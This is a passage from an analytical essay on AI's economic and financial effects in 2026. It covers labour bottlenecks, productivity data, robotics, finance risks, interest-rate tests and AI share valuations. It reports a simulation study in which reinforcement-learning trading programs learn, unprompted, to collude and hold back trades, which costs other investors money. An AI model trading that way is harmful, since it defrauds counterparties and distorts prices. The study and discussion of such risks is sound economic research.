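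Binder replies that weak links would strengthen as people moved to them. If only one task in 20 still needed people, everyone who used to do the other 19 could help with it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The formula above leaves out this effect because it holds the amount of other work fixed.

That is a good reply about the long run, but people don't change occupations easily. Korinek and colleagues report that only 10 per cent of managers and professionals who lose their jobs and find new ones move to manual or personal-service work, compared with 28 per cent of sales and office staff. An unemployed tax lawyer could retrain as an electrician, but not in time to prevent a shortage next year.

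Binder forecasts the physical quantity of goods, while Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP, which values goods at their prices. If robots made cars and steel almost free, those goods would count for less in GDP, and people would spend more of their income on things that stayed scarce, such as care from another person. Physical output could then double every year while GDP grew far more slowly. Physical output matters more than GDP for military power. If physical output doubled every year, a country two years ahead of its rival could make four times as many drones.

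### What the statistics show

AI has reached many workplaces, but most employees don't use it often. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American firms use AI, and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of surveyed companies saw any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

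Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, and two studies from 2026 show how their gains can shrink before they reach customers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes submitted per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging, but developers ordered to double their output may submit more changes without adding much value.

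The other study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, examined later stages of software production. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. The bottleneck formula would predict this gap if coding made up a little over a third of the work behind a release. Downloads did not rise to match, as more code does not create more customers.

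The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), partly because of investment in AI. This growth is hard to interpret because building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, whether or not the AI it runs ever makes anyone more productive.

Output per hour is a better test. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, estimated that it rose about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. In Fortune (2026), he interprets this as the start of a "harvest phase", in which earlier spending on AI begins to pay off, but says it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm this. But in the next figures, published in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a rise of only 2.1 per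 cent in the year to the third quarter, near the bottom of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years.

Output per hour can also rise simply because firms buy more equipment for each worker. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* finds this may be what has happened so far, since total factor productivity (TFP) has not yet shown the same improvement.

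Workers' share of US national income is falling. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Automation would have this effect, but so would anything else that raised profits faster than wages.

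None of these figures can yet show which path the economy is on, because the paths have barely separated. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected about 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it for about 10 per cent of the work within them. With the modest scenario's saving, the total productivity gain so far is

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25 per cent

With the extreme scenario's saving of 0.45 at that date, it is 0.38 per cent. The difference of 0.13 percentage points is far too small to detect in national statistics. The gap between productivity growth in 2025 and in the latest year is more than four times as large, and nobody knows how much of that comes from AI. In the model, almost all of the divergence between the scenarios occurs after 2027. If the extreme scenario is right, the effect will be obvious by 2030, when GDP would be growing by 15 per cent a year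 and nearly one in five people who had worked in offices and professions would be unemployed.

### Robots and electricity

An industrial explosion can't happen without rapid progress in robotics, which the scenarios for 2030 leave out. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to take longer to automate, partly because there is far less data on how people do it.

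Robots improved a great deal in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This is impressive for a general-purpose machine, but if the rate applies to each part, a robot handling 1,000 parts in a shift would leave 40 mistakes for someone else to fix. Language models not built for robotics do worse. In Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks with a simulated humanoid.

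Factories would also have to make the robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately. Current supplies would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as manufacturers now make. At the average pace, production would take about 15 years to reach that limit, and suppliers could expand in that time. They would have to expand much sooner to meet Binder's forecast of tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of AGI.

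Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) reports that data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency expects this to double to about 1,000 by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging already limit growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support, and they will not build all of them.

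In Binder's forecast, electricity generation takes about four years to first double, even though robots do more and more of the construction and investors spend heavily on automation. The next doubling takes only two years, but the first would depend largely on equipment makers, grid operators and construction workers who already can't keep up with demand.

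## Finance

Lenders and shareholders are funding the data centres, power stations and robots needed for a rapid expansion of AI, so the prices they accept partly reflect what they expect AI to do. Banks and investment funds also use AI in their own work, and this use could grow or stall independently of investment in AI. AI could take over trading without changing the rest of the economy, and investors could expect a transformed economy while their own banks still ran on decades-old software.

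### Trading, lending and fraud detection

On the incremental path, AI improves work that banks have long done with statistics. Progress in each kind of work depends partly on how soon a bank finds out that a decision was wrong.

| Work | What AI adds | When the bank learns whether it was right | What slows adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Spots odd payments among millions of ordinary ones | Within days or weeks, when customers complain | Blocking honest customers is costly |
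| Trading | Reads news and company reports within seconds | Within days, though luck obscures the result | Rivals copy a method that works, and the profit disappears |
| Lending | Uses more information about each borrower | After years, when borrowers repay or default | Lenders may have to explain a refusal |

Fraud detection should improve soonest. A new lending model, by contrast, can look excellent for years simply because it has never been through a recession. Banks also use AI for less risky work. The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025) mentions Goldman Sachs and HSBC among those using it for office work and for advice to wealthy customers.

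### When firms rely on the same models

Suppose ten banks lend against property, and each uses a model with a 5 per cent chance of badly underestimating the risk. If the models' errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one bank gets into trouble but almost no chance that all ten do. If the banks share one model, the chance of any trouble falls to 5 per cent, but then all ten get into trouble together. The average number of banks in trouble is the same in both cases, but sharing a model is more dangerous because a financial system can usually absorb one failure but not ten.

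The same problem could develop in markets within minutes. Trading programs built on similar models could react to bad news in the same way and sell. The price would fall, triggering sales by other programs, and funds that bought with borrowed money would then have to sell to repay their lenders. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England examined this danger in November, along with the risks when AI agents at different institutions interact.

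Many traders can sell at once even without AI. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing helped to push up French government bond yields, and many such funds follow similar strategies. AI would make this kind of selling worse if it made traders more alike, but it might not, since a pension fund and a hedge fund could give the same model very different instructions.

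AI could also speed up bank runs. A bank lets depositors withdraw money whenever they like but lends most of it out for years. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, mostly online, and the bank failed. AI agents that managed companies' cash could withdraw it within minutes of a rumour.

A bank with $100 billion of deposits and $15 billion in cash can meet withdrawals of $3 billion a day for five days, which gives it time to sell assets carefully or borrow from the central bank. If customers' AI agents withdraw $30 billion in an hour, the bank has to sell assets at whatever price it can get, and the losses could ruin it even if it was sound that morning. Each agent would be acting sensibly, because the customers who withdraw first get all their money. Regulators could delay large transfers, but customers who knew about the delay would have a reason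 to withdraw even earlier.

### Trading programs that learn not to compete

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied a different danger, collusion between trading programs. They modeled a market in which a few traders know more than everyone else about an asset's value, then ran simulations that replaced those traders with reinforcement learning programs. Nobody told the programs to cooperate and they couldn't communicate, but they learned to make larger profits than competition would normally allow.

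In a simplified example, two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Each thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for every share.

| | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $108 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $106 | $18,000 each |
| Only one holds back | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

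Both programs do better by holding back than by competing, but each would do better still by buying more while the other held back. That incentive normally causes such arrangements to break down. Dou and colleagues found two ways the programs can keep holding back despite it.

One way trading programs can collude is by watching the price. If it moves further than expected, one of them has probably traded too much, and the programs respond by trading aggressively for a while. A program that trades too much then loses more than it gains. This works only if other people's trades don't make the price too erratic to interpret.

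The other is a flaw in how the programs learn. A program that loses money on a bold trade through bad luck may stop making bold trades, so it never learns that they are profitable on average. If all the programs learn this way, they all trade cautiously, which raises their profits.

This costs other investors money. In the example, the people who sell to the two traders get $106 a share instead of $108, and the price is a worse guide to what the company is worth. When such programs limit their selling of an overpriced share, its price stays too high.

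Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, and perhaps about the law, since competition authorities mostly punish agreements. But sellers lose the same $2 a share whether or not the traders agreed. The result may not hold outside a simulation, because in a real market new traders can enter and profit by competing, and firms may replace their programs before they learn to trade less aggressively.

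### Attacks on banks and their suppliers

Regulators' most urgent concern in 2026 has been AI-enabled cyber attacks. In May, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury warned in a joint statement published by the FCA that the best models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner. The same month, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said that extreme losses from a cyber attack could strain funding and raise doubts about firms' solvency, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026).

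The damage from a cyberattack can spread to financial firms whose computers were never attacked. If an attack stops one large bank from making payments, other banks don't receive money they were counting on. They may then hold on to their cash, which leaves still more firms short. An attack on a shared software supplier could stop many banks at once.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) considers several scenarios and expects problems even in the best one, where defenders stay ahead of attackers. Banks would have to install software fixes much more often, which would make outages more likely. They would also come to depend on the few companies that supply the best AI.

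Britain has a law that lets regulators oversee suppliers that the financial system depends on, but in April a parliamentary committee complained that the government had not used it yet. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Treasury expected to choose the first suppliers this year. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has set out 12 practices for firms that adopt AI. National rules may not be enough. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) reports that the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August that the risks "will not respect national borders".

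### What superintelligence could do to markets

On the superintelligence path, whoever had the best AI might out-trade everyone else. A fund that started with $10 billion and made 1 per cent on each of 250 trading days would have about $120 billion after a year and $17 trillion after three. It could not sustain these returns, because a large buyer drives up the price of what it buys. Other investors would also become wary of trading with a fund that always won. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that chance limits how well anyone can forecast elections and similar events, even a superintelligence might have only a modest advantage in some markets.

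Assets that depend on human labour could lose value suddenly. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if investors expected transformative AGI, they would pay less for companies it could replace, particularly those whose value lies in a well-trained workforce. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. The Bank of England's July report says that events in the software industry in early 2026 showed how new AI models can make investors doubt other companies' businesses.

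Mortgage repayments depend on wages. Suppose a fifth of a bank's borrowers lose their jobs to AI, half of those default, and the bank loses 30 per cent of each defaulted loan. The bank would lose 3 per cent of its total lending. If its capital equalled 5 per cent of its loans, it would lose 60 per cent of that capital.

The Bank of England has examined a crisis that starts with disappointment about AI. In its scenario, American shares fall by 45 per cent over six quarters and British output falls by 2.2 percentage points, a milder shock than those British banks had already withstood in stress tests. In a crisis that started because AI worked too well, technology shares might instead soar while mortgages, office buildings and income tax revenue deteriorated together.

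Supervisors might also be too slow. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board said regulators were still at an "early stage" of tracking AI's risks to finance. Its current consultation on modernising supervision runs until January 2027. The Bank of England's July report cites a METR time horizon of 16 hours, which was out of date by November. Central banks can lend quickly in an emergency, but they first have to know which firms are in danger.

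### What interest rates imply about growth

If investors expected AI to make nearly everyone much richer soon, interest rates should already be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, base a test on this idea. In its simplest form, it uses a standard formula:

r = d + a × g

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the growth rate of incomes. Impatience, d, is how much people prefer money now to money in a year, and a measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If a is 1, a person whose income doubles values an extra dollar half as much.

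People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. In the standard formula, the interest rate equals d plus a times the growth rate, where d is the rate at which people discount the future and a measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. With d at 1 per cent and a at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent gives 11 per cent.

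Fear of catastrophe raises interest rates, just as the expectation of great wealth does. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that nobody will be alive to collect a debt, a lender needs about 5 percentage points more interest to compensate. High rates therefore can't show whether investors expect great wealth or extinction, but low rates should mean they expect neither.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post. They pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

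The test detects certainty much better than it detects a serious possibility. Suppose that growth will be 2 per cent for ten years, then either stay there or jump to 10 per cent for the next twenty. With the same d and a, the formula gives these average rates on a 30-year loan.

| Chance that investors give to the jump | Real interest rate on a 30-year loan |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
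| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

Even a one-in-five chance of explosive growth would raise the interest rate by only 0.6 percentage points, a change that many other factors could hide. The effect is small because lenders value a dollar repaid under ordinary growth far more than one repaid when everybody is rich, so the ordinary-growth scenario largely determines the rate.

Economists have raised other objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brought only more of today's goods, people would soon have enough of them, but if it brought cures and products that don't yet exist, money might stay very valuable and saving for them would make sense. People might also save more if they feared losing their jobs to AI or were unsure what was coming.

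Competition for wealth would also push interest rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models people competing to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, because the wealthy will own most of it. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3 per cent to between 10 and 16 per cent.

Long-term rates have risen, and government bond yields in several advanced economies are near their highest in almost two decades, according to the Bank of England's November report. But the Bank attributes the rise in Britain mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, which led investors to expect higher official rates. It says fiscal and political worries mattered more in France. It also thinks borrowing to build data centres may be raising real rates around the world, which could happen on either trajectory. These yields include compensation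 for inflation, so a bond that paid 6 per cent when investors expected 3 per cent inflation would have a real rate of about 3 per cent, the rate the formula gives for ordinary growth.

### Bond yields around model releases

A more direct approach is to measure how bond prices change when investors learn something new about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks, although they should have risen if faster AI progress meant faster growth for everyone.

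To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They found falls as unusual as the real one about 4 per cent of the time using 15 trading days on either side of each date, but 13 per cent of the time using 30 days. They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected general AI sooner or later than before. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected it sooner.

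The standard formula does not easily explain this result. Taken literally, it implies that each release either cut expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or made an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, less likely. Over 30 releases, the cuts would add up to nearly 1.5 points, an implausible response to good news about a technology.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI may enrich shareholders while buyers of safe bonds expect to become poorer. The rich may save most of their gains and put some of them into bonds. Or faster growth may make the American government more likely to repay its debts, as The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes. The cost of insuring against an American default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against the last explanation.

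Andrews and Farboodi also cite *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around releases of models that the public can't download. That would make sense if investors expect downloadable models to spread the gains from AI more widely.

The study is good evidence that bond investors take AI seriously, but it undermines the interest-rate test, which treats low yields as a sign that investors think transformative AI is far away. Low yields can't show this if news of faster AI progress lowers them.

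### The share prices of late 2026

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Fortune reports that the shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45 per cent above the offer price by 4 December, which implies a value of nearly $2.2 trillion.

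To justify a valuation of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would need enormous profits but not a transformed economy. If investors pay 25 times a company's annual profit, Anthropic would have to earn $70 billion a year. If those profits take ten years to arrive and investors want a 10 per cent annual return, it would have to earn about $180 billion a year by then, which is a little over half a per cent of current annual American output.

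The price is also compatible with a small chance of a far higher value. If Anthropic would be worth $25 trillion in a transformed economy and $1 trillion otherwise, a 3 per cent chance of transformation makes it worth about $1.7 trillion today. An investor who expects Anthropic to become a very successful software company could therefore agree on the price with one who sees a small chance of superintelligence.

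The wider market is just as ambiguous. In its July report, the Bank of England estimates that AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, compared with a quarter in 2022. But share prices reflect profits, and AI companies could increase theirs by taking revenue from other firms or replacing paid workers, even if the economy grew no faster. Conversely, AI could transform the economy while competition between developers gave most of the benefit to their customers.

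AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reports that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data centre construction.

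On the day the Nasdaq fell, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. One day's trading proves little, but the worries that Reuters lists are about money and politics, not about whether the technology works. These worries fit the incremental view's emphasis on slow adoption, but they don't refute the superintelligence view, whose supporters also expect AI to need huge numbers of chips and data centres and would see a halt to construction as a real obstacle.

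Much of the money for building AI infrastructure is now borrowed. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) cites a Bank of England estimate that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's total. Some of the revenue supporting this borrowing is circular, because technology companies invest in AI developers that then buy those companies' products.

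EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Bailey warned in November that AI investment could threaten financial stability if profits arrive late. Delay is especially costly for chips, which may be out of date within a few years. Suppose a company spends $1 trillion on chips that last five years and has to pay investors 10 per cent a year. If revenue starts at once, the chips have to earn about $264 billion a year. If it starts three years late, that rises to about $767 billion a year for the remaining two years. An investor could therefore be right that AI will transform the economy and still lose most of the money if customers start paying three years later than expected.
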